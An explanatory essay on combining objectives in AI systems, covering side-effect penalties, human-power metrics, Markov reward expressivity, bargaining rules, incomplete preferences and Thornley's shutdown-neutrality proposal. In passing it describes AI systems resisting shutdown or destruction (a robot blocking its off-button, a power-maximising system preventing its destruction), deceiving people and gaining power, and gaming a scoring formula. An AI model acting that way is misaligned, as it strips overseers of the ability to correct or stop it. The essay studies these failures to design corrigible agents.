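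But non-obstruction can be very strict. Suppose the attainable values for wheat, boats and electricity described what the residents could achieve. Every dam lowers the value for wheat, so a non-obstructive system couldn't build any. It couldn't even offer a plan that was 1% worse for one goal and far better for all the others. Defenders can answer that the goals should be broader, such as making a good living in the valley, so that cheap electricity can make up for lost fields. That makes the condition less strict, but someone then has to decide which losses a broader goal allows. The system also needs an accurate model of what people would do to pursue each goal. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses non-obstruction formally. It also analyses a condition on how a system responds to shutdown instructions, and shows that this second condition is enough to preserve human autonomy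 and avoid harm to the user.

A more ambitious proposal makes people's power the whole objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's attainable value for a goal as the probability that she reaches it. These values all run from 0 to 1, so the system can compare them across people. In the 2026 version, the probability also shrinks with delay, and a person's power in bits is

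power = log₂ ( sum over her possible goals of (attainable value)² )

A farmer who can choose between a guaranteed wheat harvest and a guaranteed flock of sheep has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, which lead to four different results, she has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The system needs a model of how she would act given each possible goal, including her mistakes, but it doesn't need to know which goal she has.

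The system then combines everyone's power with a formula that gives most weight to the people who have least, and a number ξ controls how strongly it protects them. Suppose the large dam takes the farmer from 1 bit to 0. With ξ = 2, no gain in power for three other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for her loss, but a large enough gain for four people can. With ξ = 3, it would take a large enough gain for eight. Heitzig and Potham call ξ a normative parameter. It sets the trade-off between the farmer's power and her neighbours' power, as λ sets the trade-off between welfare and the AUP penalty. ξ still has to be chosen even if every attainable value is put on a scale from 0 to 1.

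The evidence so far consists of proofs about simple models and informal predictions, and some of the predictions are unwelcome. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, or gain more power for itself than it gives to them. It would usually let people pause it, but it would probably prevent them from destroying it, because people would then permanently lose its help. AUP's penalty on increases in the system's options discourages this kind of resistance, so measuring people's options instead gives up one of AUP's main attractions.

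## When several objectives have no common scale

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts a few standard assumptions must choose weights such as AUP's λ. He was combining the preferences of several people, but his theorem applies equally well to several objectives in one AI system.

### Why the axioms lead to weighted sums

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state the theorem with three assumptions:

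1. Each component, whether a person or an objective, has a utility function.
2. The overall preference also has a utility function.
3. If two lotteries have the same expected utility for every component, they have the same expected utility overall.

The overall utility function must then be a weighted sum of the components' functions, plus a constant that affects no choice. The third assumption is a weak form of unanimity. A stronger form requires the overall preference to favour whatever every component favours, and then no weight needs to be negative.

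To see why, suppose there are two components, and a lottery gives them expected utilities x and y. By the third assumption, the lottery's overall value W depends only on x and y. Now toss a coin between two lotteries. The new x and y lie halfway between the old ones, and because the overall preference has a utility function, the new W lies halfway too. The same is true of every other proportion. Only a flat surface behaves like this, so

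W = a·x + b·y + c

The theorem doesn't determine the weights a and b. All three ways of adding Ann's and Ben's utilities satisfy its assumptions, though each sends them to a different city.

Anyone who rejects weighted sums therefore has to reject an axiom or unanimity. This applies to the residents who prefer the medium dam to both the small and the large one. An equal chance of the small or the large dam does better on average in both welfare and penalty. If the residents still prefer the medium dam to this lottery, they reject unanimity. If they prefer the lottery, they violate independence, because they rank it above the medium dam and so above both of its possible outcomes.

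### Averaging before or after multiplying

People often multiply two scores instead of adding them, which favours balanced results. Suppose an engineer rates the flood protection of an upper and a lower village, each from 0 to 10. She can build a high wall at either village, build low walls at both, or toss a coin to decide which village gets the high wall.

| Option | Expected protection, upper | Expected protection, lower | Average first, then multiply | Multiply first, then average |
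|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall, upper village | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High wall, lower village | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between them | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Low walls at both | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

If she averages first, the coin toss scores 25, although each of its results scores 0. No utility function over outcomes can rank a lottery above both of its results. She has violated the independence axiom, as did the developer who penalised a chatbot's distance from a reference policy.

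If she multiplies first, she has a utility function, which gives 0 to a high wall at either village and 16 to low walls at both. As *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, a formula applied to each complete history is still a function from histories to real numbers, however complicated it is. But she now breaks unanimity, because she builds the low walls even though both villages expect more protection from the coin toss.

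In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) argue that the right order depends on how people use the results. In their example, a taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and a train costs 5 and takes 30. A commuter with a monthly budget who has to be on time three days in four cares about averages over many trips, while one who must never be late cares about each trip. The first reason for averaging doesn't apply to a wall that the engineer will build only once, because one village will never get its turn.

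She might still defend the coin toss as fair because it gives both villages an equal chance. That is a serious argument against independence, but a defender of utility functions can reply that fairness is part of the outcome. "A wall at the upper village after a fair toss" may be better than "a wall at the upper village because the engineer lives there", and a utility function can rank one above the other.

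### What a single reward can express

Reinforcement learning adds a further restriction because developers normally use a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's present situation and action. Some goals can be represented by a utility function over whole histories but not by any Markov reward.

Suppose a van stops at two shelters and leaves either food or blankets at each. Its designer wants one shelter to get food and the other blankets, and doesn't mind which. Let f₁ and f₂ be the rewards for leaving food at the first and second shelters, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for leaving blankets. The two acceptable plans earn f₁ + b₂ and b₁ + f₂. The two unacceptable plans earn f₁ + f₂ and b₁ + b₂. Each pair of totals adds up to f₁ + f₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

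This example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may pick any direction but should always move in that direction. Any Markov reward that makes always going up and always going right both optimal also makes it optimal to go up on some squares and right on others. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in tiny environments that usually had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets needn't resemble anything a designer would want, so these results don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

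The designer can often solve it by adding to the description of the situation. If the van's situation includes what it has already delivered, she can reward it for leaving something different at the second shelter. She can also use two rewards, one that counts food deliveries and one that counts blanket deliveries, and require at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there are several Markov rewards that together pick it out.

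Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what a Markov reward requires. If preferences over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a reward always exists, because each step can earn the change in utility that it brings. But the agent may need to remember its whole history to calculate that change. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, under which the utility of a first step t followed by a history h is

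u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. The first step can shrink the differences between later histories, but it can't reverse their order. The van's designer violates this axiom, since food is the better second delivery after blankets and the worse one after food. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences it helps to express.

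Skalse and Abate apply the same kind of test to agents with several rewards, asking whether a single Markov reward can rank all policies as a given rule does. Matching only the best policy would be too weak a test, because any fixed policy is optimal under some reward. Training also rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. They prove that if any single reward reproduces the rule's ranking, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Harsanyi's theorem covers finitely many outcomes and all lotteries over them. This result extends it to infinitely many histories and only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

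| Rule | One Markov reward? | One utility function over histories? |
|---|---|---|
| Add up two average totals with fixed weights | Yes | Yes |
| Always move in the same direction | No | Yes |
| Maximise the average square root of total reward | No | Yes |
| Multiply two average totals | No | No |
| Maximise the lower of two average totals | No | No |

The answers in the last two rows have exceptions, such as when the same total is always lower. The third row is a standard way to represent caution about risk. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express it if rewards keep at least half their value with each step of delay, as in almost all applications.

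Side-effect penalties such as AUP are examples of what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as what it does. Another example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". For a given environment, a designer could list the situations from which return is possible and write an ordinary reward that has the same effect. But she would need a new list for each environment, and making one requires knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary.

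Developers can still train agents on such goals. Skalse and Abate cite existing methods for several of them and suggest that one general method could handle any smooth formula for combining average totals. They leave open how much worse an agent would do if it used the closest single reward instead. The difference might be small for many goals, so a proof that no single reward captures a goal exactly is only a weak reason to abandon rewards.

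### Bargaining between objectives

The best-known rule for multiplying objectives comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining. Each side has a fallback value d, which is what it gets if the talks fail, and the rule chooses the option with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Suppose Ann and Ben will stay at home if they can't agree, and both value that at 0. The product of their utilities is 0 for Amsterdam and Cardiff, and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 for Bangkok. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 4 multiplies every product by 4, so Bangkok wins whatever units we use, whereas changing the units can change which city has the highest sum.

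But the best option now depends on each person's fallback, which is what they get if they don't agree. If Ben's fallback is a solo trip worth 0.4 to him, the best option is a lottery with a 40% chance of Amsterdam and a 60% chance of Bangkok. The rule can also reward threats. Suppose two people are dividing a dollar, and one can destroy $20 of the other's money if the talks fail. The one who can make this threat gets the whole dollar.

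A designer could apply the same bargaining method to welfare and the AUP penalty, without choosing λ. If the fallback is waiting, no dam improves on it in both welfare and penalty, so the system waits forever. If the fallback combines the welfare of waiting with the penalty of the large dam, the system chooses the small dam, which has the highest product, 6 × 6 = 36. Two objectives in a machine have no natural fallback, so the designer would have to invent one, and her choice would determine the outcome, as λ did before.

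Other bargaining rules give different answers. Suppose Ann can pick up a dollar from the pavement, and Ben, walking behind her, can pick up a second dollar, plus hers if she leaves it. Nash's rule gives them $1 each. A rule from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get. Ben could get $2 and Ann only $1, so he gets $1.33 and she gets $0.67.

### Protecting the worst-served objective

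Maximin applies the hospital robot's worst-case rule to objectives, ranking options by whichever objective does worst. It ignores everything else, so it would turn down any improvement for the upper village, however large, to avoid a tiny loss for a worse-protected lower village. Skalse and Abate give a softer version:

soft minimum = (J₁·exp(−αJ₁) + J₂·exp(−αJ₂)) / (exp(−αJ₁) + exp(−αJ₂))

J₁ and J₂ are the expected values of the two objectives. The formula averages them but gives more weight to the lower one, and α sets how much more. The result approaches the ordinary average as α approaches 0 and the minimum as α becomes very large. Suppose one flood plan gives the villages expected protection of 6 and 2, and another gives them 3.5 each.

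| α | Uneven plan (6 and 2) | Even plan (3.5 each) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.00 | 3.50 | Uneven |
| 0.1 | 3.61 | 3.50 | Uneven |
| 0.2 | 3.24 | 3.50 | Even |
| 1 | 2.07 | 3.50 | Even |

This formula has a defect that a designer could easily miss. With α = 1, protection levels of 6 and 2 score 2.07, but levels of 5 and 2 score 2.14, so a system could raise its score by weakening the upper village's wall. Raising the higher value reduces its weight in the average, which can make the average fall. The formula −exp(−J₁) − exp(−J₂) also favours the lower value but doesn't have this defect.

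Maximin and its soft versions require a common scale, as the robot's rule does, but Nash's product works with any units. When a rule of this kind uses expected values, it ranks the engineer's coin toss above a high wall at either village, so it also violates the independence axiom.

### Choosing the units by formula

To avoid judging the weights case by case, some researchers use a fixed formula, called a normalisation, to put every utility function on the same scale. Scaling Ann's and Ben's utilities to run from 0 to 1 was one example. The result can depend on which formula they choose.

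Stuart Armstrong, who wants to combine a person's partial preferences into one utility function, gives an example about a world of 100 people. Under one preference, each additional smile makes the world worse by 2 points. Under the other, the number of smiles doesn't matter up to 94, and each one after that makes the world better by 2 points. The first preference puts a world with no smiles 200 points above a world where everybody smiles, and the second puts it 12 points below. Three formulas rescale these gaps in different ways, treating all 101 possible numbers of smiles alike:

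| What the formula sets to 1 for each preference | Gap in favour of no smiles | Gap in favour of all smiles | Best world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best world minus average world | 2.00 | 1.04 | Nobody smiles |
| Best world minus worst world | 1.00 | 1.00 | A tie |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | 3.43 | 6.48 | Everybody smiles |

Armstrong uses the formula in the first row and likes how it treats a preference against just one world. With 101 worlds, that preference gets a gap of 101 points between the bad world and the rest, so the bad world is almost always avoided, but the other hundred remain available. A preference for just one world gets a gap of only about 1, which is too small to rule out the other hundred. This is a reasonable idea of compromise, but people with a different idea will choose another row.

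The formulas also give voters different reasons to lie. When each voter's scores run from 0 to 1, voters can gain by pretending that every outcome is either perfect or worthless. The formula based on standard deviation discourages this, because extreme scores have a larger standard deviation and so shrink more. But it works well only if the voters agree on how likely each outcome is.

A formula can even create preferences that nobody has. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong describes a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt. The robot prefers an egg to be further left on the belt, but has no view about whether an egg on the belt is better or worse than one on the floor. Because positions on the belt can't be compared with the floor, the method gives the two groups the same average value. Suppose the floor is worth 0 and the belt has four places, each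 worth 1 point less than the one to its left. The places get 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the robot now has a reason to move eggs from the floor to the left end of the belt. Armstrong calls the resulting values "very odd". He fixes this case by using another of the robot's preferences, that only preferences about the sorting bins should count, but the fix works only because the robot happens to have that preference.

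### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

Some critics think the problem is requiring a single ranking. In 2018, Peter Eckersley argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a utility function in the strict sense. He relied on impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

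A simple case shows how these theorems work. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 90. In a second world, the same people have 91 each, and there are 100 more people with a welfare of 10. The second world seems better, since everyone in the first is better off and the added lives are worth living. In a third world, all 200 people have a welfare of 60. This seems better again, because total welfare rises from 10,100 to 12,000 and everyone is equal. If we keep repeating these two steps, we eventually reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. By transitivity, that world must be better than the first, which most people find very hard to believe.

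Every complete and transitive ranking conflicts with at least one of these judgements. Eckersley concluded that a machine with such a ranking will violate some strong moral intuition with complete confidence. He proposed that machines should be uncertain about their objectives instead. They could leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign probabilities to several complete rankings.

His argument gives designers a good reason not to treat one formula for the value of a population as settled. It is no stronger against utility functions than against other complete rankings, since the theorems also apply to a system that uses maximin or a strict order of priorities. Some philosophers would also reply that one of the intuitions is mistaken. A system that divides its confidence among several rankings still has to choose an action. If each ranking has a utility function and the system adds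 these functions together, weighted by its confidence in each, the result is a single utility function, and the designer has had to put the rankings on a common scale.

### Values that people don't trade off

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that some of those values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. Someone choosing between caring for a sick parent and taking a job abroad may weigh loyalty against ambition without any exchange rate in mind, and her choice doesn't show that she had one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want researchers to study when people put their values on one scale and when they refuse to. They think learning a reward from human choices is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

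For other tasks, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They see this as a way for people with different values to live together, with many systems serving different purposes and none maximising the combined preferences of humanity.

In the valley, a flood-planning system might have to meet the safety code for public engineers, consult the residents before closing a road, and report what each dam would cost the farmers. None of these duties requires a value for λ. But duties can conflict, as when consultation would delay urgent repairs, and then someone has to decide which matters more. A role doesn't remove these trade-offs, but it narrows the range of conflicts and establishes who should settle them, which is better than using a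 number that one engineer picks alone.

### Whether one reward is enough

On the other side, David Silver and colleagues proposed in 2021 that "reward is enough". Bowling and colleagues summarise this as the hypothesis that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They distinguish it from an older claim by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that maximising the expected total of a single reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. The expressivity theorems bear on Sutton's claim. An agent could learn language, planning and social skills from a reward that expresses nobody's values correctly, so Silver's hypothesis could be true even if Sutton's claim is false.

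Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single reward is not enough. According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew's group argues that agents with several rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that agents with one reward can't, using qualitative arguments and evidence from biology. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds more recent evidence that individual dopamine neurons, which many researchers thought broadcast one reward signal, respond to errors in predicting different features. It also describes simulations in which agents made up of several competing "selves" outperformed agents with a single reward in complex and changing environments.

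This evidence suggests that several signals can help an agent learn, but it doesn't show that the agent's goals can't be combined. The same paper concedes that having many drives doesn't refute Sutton's claim, because a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and fear into one number, and the agent's situation can include whatever changes their weights. The paper's stronger example is an animal that gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk within a limit. Suppose a day of foraging carries a 2% risk, a day at home carries none, and the limit is 1% on average. The animal does best by foraging on a random half of its days. With a single reward, it would never need to randomize, because some non-random policy is always at least as good.

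For chatbots, *LEMUR* (2026) warns that fitting one reward to human comparisons can blur distinct criteria. This can happen even when preferences aren't circular, so Nash learning doesn't necessarily fix it. Scoring accuracy and kindness separately, for example, would make their weighting visible, and a weighted sum of those scores might then be adequate.

### Leaving the choice to the user

Rădulescu and colleagues keep several objectives without giving up utility functions. They argue that a compromise between objectives should be judged by how useful it is to the people it is for, so the user's utility function should determine which compromise to choose. But designers often don't know that function when they train the system. In that case, the system should learn a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have.

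They describe two situations that call for this. In the first, the trade-off will become known later, as when the objectives are goods whose market prices keep changing. The system can prepare a set of plans and pick one once the prices are known. In the second, nobody ever writes the function down. A seriously ill patient may want the best chance of a cure and the fewest side effects, but find it very hard to say in advance how she would trade one against the other. A doctor can show her the treatments that might be best and let her choose.

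The options a user sees depend on which utility functions the designers allow. In the valley, the designers could safely leave out the badly placed dam, because the small dam beats it on both welfare and penalty. If they assumed that residents value options by a weighted sum, they would also leave out the medium dam, and the residents would never learn that it was possible. Allowing other functions keeps the medium dam on the list, but makes lists longer in larger problems.

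This seems the best approach when a decision is important and rare enough for people to make it themselves. It is less useful for a system that must act thousands of times a day without asking. It also assumes that the user's choice reflects a utility function she already has, but a patient may fully understand two treatments and still find that neither is better.

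## Incomplete preferences

The patient who finds neither treatment better, and doesn't find them equally good, violates the completeness axiom, so no single utility function can represent her preferences. Philosophers and economists model such preferences with several utility functions. Some AI safety researchers want to give machines incomplete preferences on purpose.

### Neither better nor equal

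Two options are incomparable when neither is preferred to the other and they aren't equal. To distinguish this from a tie, philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang imagine a small improvement to one of the options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies this test to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student prefers neither. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If the options had been equal, fighting would now be better. He still has no preference, so they weren't equal.

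Ignorance can produce the same result. If someone slips a dollar into one of two sealed boxes, we still don't know which box holds more money. Opening the boxes would settle that question, but the student could know exactly how much he would achieve and how much his mother would suffer and still prefer neither option. Some philosophers reply that one option must be better and he can't tell which, though Wang notes that this is a minority view.

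John Broome, another philosopher, thinks such cases are vague. Suppose the student's prospects as a soldier improve by tiny steps, from peeling potatoes to shortening the war by a year. At the start he should clearly stay, and at the end he should clearly go. If the options are incomparable in the middle, going is definitely neither better nor worse than staying at that point. On Broome's view, it is neither true nor false there that going is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man who is losing his hair is bald. The two views differ on what is true of the student, but a designer can model either with a set of precise rankings, each a reasonable way to settle the matter.

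Some evidence suggests that ordinary preferences are incomplete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a study of two plans for a polluted beach, a full clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. When researchers asked 104 people to choose, 48% picked the full clean-up. When they asked another 170 people for the figure that would make the two plans equally good, only 12% gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that many people have no settled preference in such cases. This follows partly from their definition of a preference as something that must stay the same when irrelevant details change. A more direct sign of incomparability, which they also mention, is a willingness to pay a small price to postpone the decision, since a person who faces an exact tie has no reason to pay.

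### Several utility functions at once

The standard model gives the agent a set U of utility functions and requires them to agree:

x is preferred to y if and only if EU(x) > EU(y) for every utility function in U

If every function gives x and y the same expected utility, the agent is indifferent. If some functions favour x and others favour y, the options are incomparable. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler, 2025) explains how someone can come to have such preferences. They regard several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide, and reach no verdict when the functions conflict. *The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau) drops completeness from a well-known set of axioms for choice under uncertainty. A convex set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences, where "convex" means that the set includes every mixture of any two of its members.

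Suppose the residents of the river valley consider every penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 2 reasonable. Each λ gives a different utility function, welfare − λ × penalty.

| | Welfare | Penalty | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest | 6 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Middling | 7 | 5.5 | 4.25 | −4 |
| Large | 10 | 8 | 6 | −6 |
| Clumsy | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | −5 |

Each score is linear in λ, so an option that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it in between. Modest therefore beats wait, middling and clumsy. But large beats modest at λ = 0.5 and loses to it at λ = 2, so those two are incomparable. They also pass the small-improvement test. Raising modest's welfare from 6 to 6.5 gives it a score of 5.5 at λ = 0.5, still below large's 6. Modest's welfare would have to rise by more than 1 for it to beat large at both ends.

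The system prefers the modest option to waiting, but has no preference between the large option and either of them. This lack of preference can't be a tie, because if the large option tied with both, they would also tie with each other.

The same mathematics can also describe a designer's ignorance of a person's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke discuss methods that keep every model consistent with what the person has said so far, and count one option as "necessarily preferred" to another if all those models rank it at least as high. Asking the person more questions shrinks the set of models. But if the residents really find modest and large incomparable, no further question about their present preferences will reduce the set to a single λ.

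The designers still have to choose the range, so they have replaced one disputed number with two. If the range started at 0.7 instead of 0.5, every λ in it would favour the modest dam over the large one, and the hard choice would disappear. The advantage of a range is that a small mistake usually does less damage. A system with a single, slightly wrong λ may build the wrong dam without warning, but a slightly wrong range is more likely to turn a clear preference into an open question, or the reverse.

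### A swap that wastes welfare

The main objection to incomplete preferences is that an agent can trade its way to something worse. Suppose the flood-planning system has a permit for the large dam, and a ministry offers two exchanges:

1. It can swap large, with welfare 10 and penalty 8, for modest.
2. It can then swap modest for a worse large dam, with welfare 9.5 and penalty 8.

The system has no preference in either exchange. The worse large dam scores higher than modest at λ = 0.5 (5.5 against 5) but lower at λ = 2 (−6.5 against 2). If the system accepts both offers, it loses 0.5 units of welfare and gains nothing, which is a loss at every λ. The academic with circular preferences ended up worse off because she preferred each new contract, whereas the system's preferences allow each swap without requiring it.

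*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proposes a rule that prevents this loss. The agent first finds all the plans that are acceptable now, roughly those to which it prefers no available plan. Among these, it avoids any plan that is worse than one it could have chosen earlier. After giving up the large dam, the system can still keep the modest option, but it can't accept the worse large dam. If it knows about both offers in advance, it rules out the double swap at the start and chooses between keeping the large dam and ending with the modest option.

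Petersen's rule resembles Thornley's policy of never choosing an option that you like less than something you have turned down. When the academic's preferences were circular, Thornley's policy sometimes forced her to act against them. Petersen's rule never does this, because it only breaks ties between plans that are already acceptable, but it requires preferences that aren't circular.

Petersen proves that an agent that follows the rule and knows which choices are coming will never carry out a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another available plan. This also holds under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice doesn't need that condition. These results answer the objection that incomplete preferences must lead to avoidable losses, though, as with Thornley's policy,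 training may not produce an agent that follows the rule.

### Whether the rule fills the gaps

A system that refuses the worse large dam behaves as if it preferred the modest one. If it gains another such preference with every choice, it might end up acting like an agent with complete preferences, and the gaps in its preferences would affect only its early choices. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

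In the valley example, suppose the system has swapped large for modest and refused the worse large dam. The ministry now offers an improved large dam, with welfare 10.5 and penalty 8. This dam isn't worse than anything the system has turned down, so the system may take it or keep modest. If the ministry also raises modest's welfare to 6.1, the system may still choose either. The rule has closed the gap between modest and the worse large dam, but the small-improvement test still shows a gap between modest and the improved one, so no utility function can describe which choices the system regards as acceptable.

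Petersen proves more generally that agents that keep discovering new choices can still choose freely among the available options whenever those options are incomparable with one another and nothing the agents have encountered is better than any of them. He also gives a lower limit on how many such options there will always be, but this result assumes that comparability is transitive. Comparability isn't transitive in the valley, since wait and clumsy are each comparable with modest but not with each other. His results about discovery also don't cover chance events.

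Petersen argues that when the agent knows in advance which choices it will face, following a plan doesn't complete its preferences. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once we see which way the mule is walking, we can predict what it will reach, but it was free to pick either, and it might pick the other tomorrow.

A commenter replies that safety depends on what the agent does after it has picked. Suppose it can't compare a future in which someone presses its shutdown button with one in which nobody does. It might pick a plan for the second future and then stop its operators from interfering. Petersen agrees that free choice at the start is not enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions. The objection seems right about a single long plan, and Petersen's reply seems right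 about repeated choices.

Another problem is that the rule also permits complete preferences. A system that fixes λ at 1 and always maximises the resulting score never breaks the rule. A system can therefore keep its gaps, but the rule gives it no reason to, and a designer who wants them has to find a training method that preserves them.

### Subagents that make a contract

The AI researcher John Wentworth asked what utility function the world's financial markets have, and first argued that they have none. If each trader maximises a utility function and can veto any trade, the market as a whole may be impossible to exploit even though its preferences are incomplete. He therefore suggested modelling any such system as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function.

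Wentworth has since changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with Lorell, argues that the subagents would agree to a contract that completes the committee's preferences. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only when both prefer the new one.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
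| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. John could promise to allow the first swap if David promised to allow the second.

Whether David should agree depends on how often each swap comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time. They then get one offer to swap, for anchovy if they have mushroom or for pepperoni if they have anchovy.

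| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both always give way | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| John gives way, and David's promise has a 1 in 4 chance of being binding | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

If both always give way, David does worse than with no agreement. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign. With the right odds, they have anchovy exactly as often as before and pepperoni replaces all the mushroom, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever a system prefers B to A and can't compare C with either. In the valley example, B is the large dam, A is the worse large dam and C is the modest one. Only preferences without such gaps are stable, and those fit a utility function.

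The argument has several weak points, which its proponents acknowledge. David and John ignore the future when they trade but consider it carefully when they sign a contract. This is odd for a single agent, though less odd if a designer or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. If they expect different offers, there may be no odds that both will accept. The values that matter may also change over time, since a topping that nobody likes can be worth having if someone else will trade sausage for it. Even without these problems, a complete ranking of toppings wouldn't determine the committee's choices between lotteries.

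Petersen rejects the claim that incomplete preferences lead to such losses, and the table helps show why. An agent that considers whole plans will reject the plan in the first row without needing a contract, because both utility functions rank the third row above it. It will still have no preference between the second and third rows, since David's utility is higher in one and John's in the other. So the argument works against a committee whose members veto one trade at a time, but it doesn't show that every capable agent will complete its preferences.

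### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The main proposal for using incomplete preferences concerns shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to press the button if it has the opposite preference. To avoid both outcomes, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between histories of the same length.

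Suppose a delivery robot has a 50% chance of being shut down at noon. Blocking its shutdown button would reduce that chance to 10% but take as long as delivering one parcel.

| | Parcels if shut down at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening | Chance of running until evening | Average parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 6 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Block the button | 2 | 5 | 90% | 4.7 |

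A robot that maximises the average number of parcels delivered blocks the shutdown button, because blocking makes a longer run more likely. Thornley's robot compares the options separately for each length of run. Leaving the button alone delivers 3 parcels rather than 2 in a short run and 6 rather than 5 in a long one, so the robot leaves it alone, however likely each length is. To behave this way, the robot must lack preferences between histories of different lengths and also follow a principle for choosing between lotteries that ignores shifts in probability between those lengths. The argument also assumes that blocking the button reduces deliveries. If it didn't, these preferences would give the robot no reason to leave the button alone.

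Outcomes of different lengths have to be incomparable for the robot, rather than equally good. If 3 parcels by noon were exactly as good as both 5 by evening and 6 by evening, then 6 by evening would be no better than 5, and the robot would have no preference for doing its job better.

To train such agents, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) used gridworlds in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the episode longer. Their training reward, DReST, discounts repeated histories of the same length, so an agent that always chooses one length earns less than an agent that varies. They scored the results on two measures:

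Neutrality = − sum over lengths l of P(l) · log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = sum over lengths l of P(l) · (expected coins at length l) / (most coins expected at length l)

P(l) is the probability that the episode has length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. In the parcel example, where parcels replace coins, leaving the button alone has a neutrality and a usefulness of 1, while blocking it has a neutrality of 0.47 and a usefulness of 0.82.

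According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures in gridworlds. A neutral agent also passes the small-improvement test, because adding a coin to the longer episode leaves its choices evenly split. The gridworld results are evidence that training can produce the intended choices, but they are much weaker evidence about a capable system that knows what shutdown means, since an agent could learn to randomise over episode lengths in small puzzles without doing so elsewhere.

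### What neutrality costs

Thorstad mainly objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short episode, or press the button to get a long episode and collect 10.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Press half the time | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Always press | 0 | 1 | 10 |

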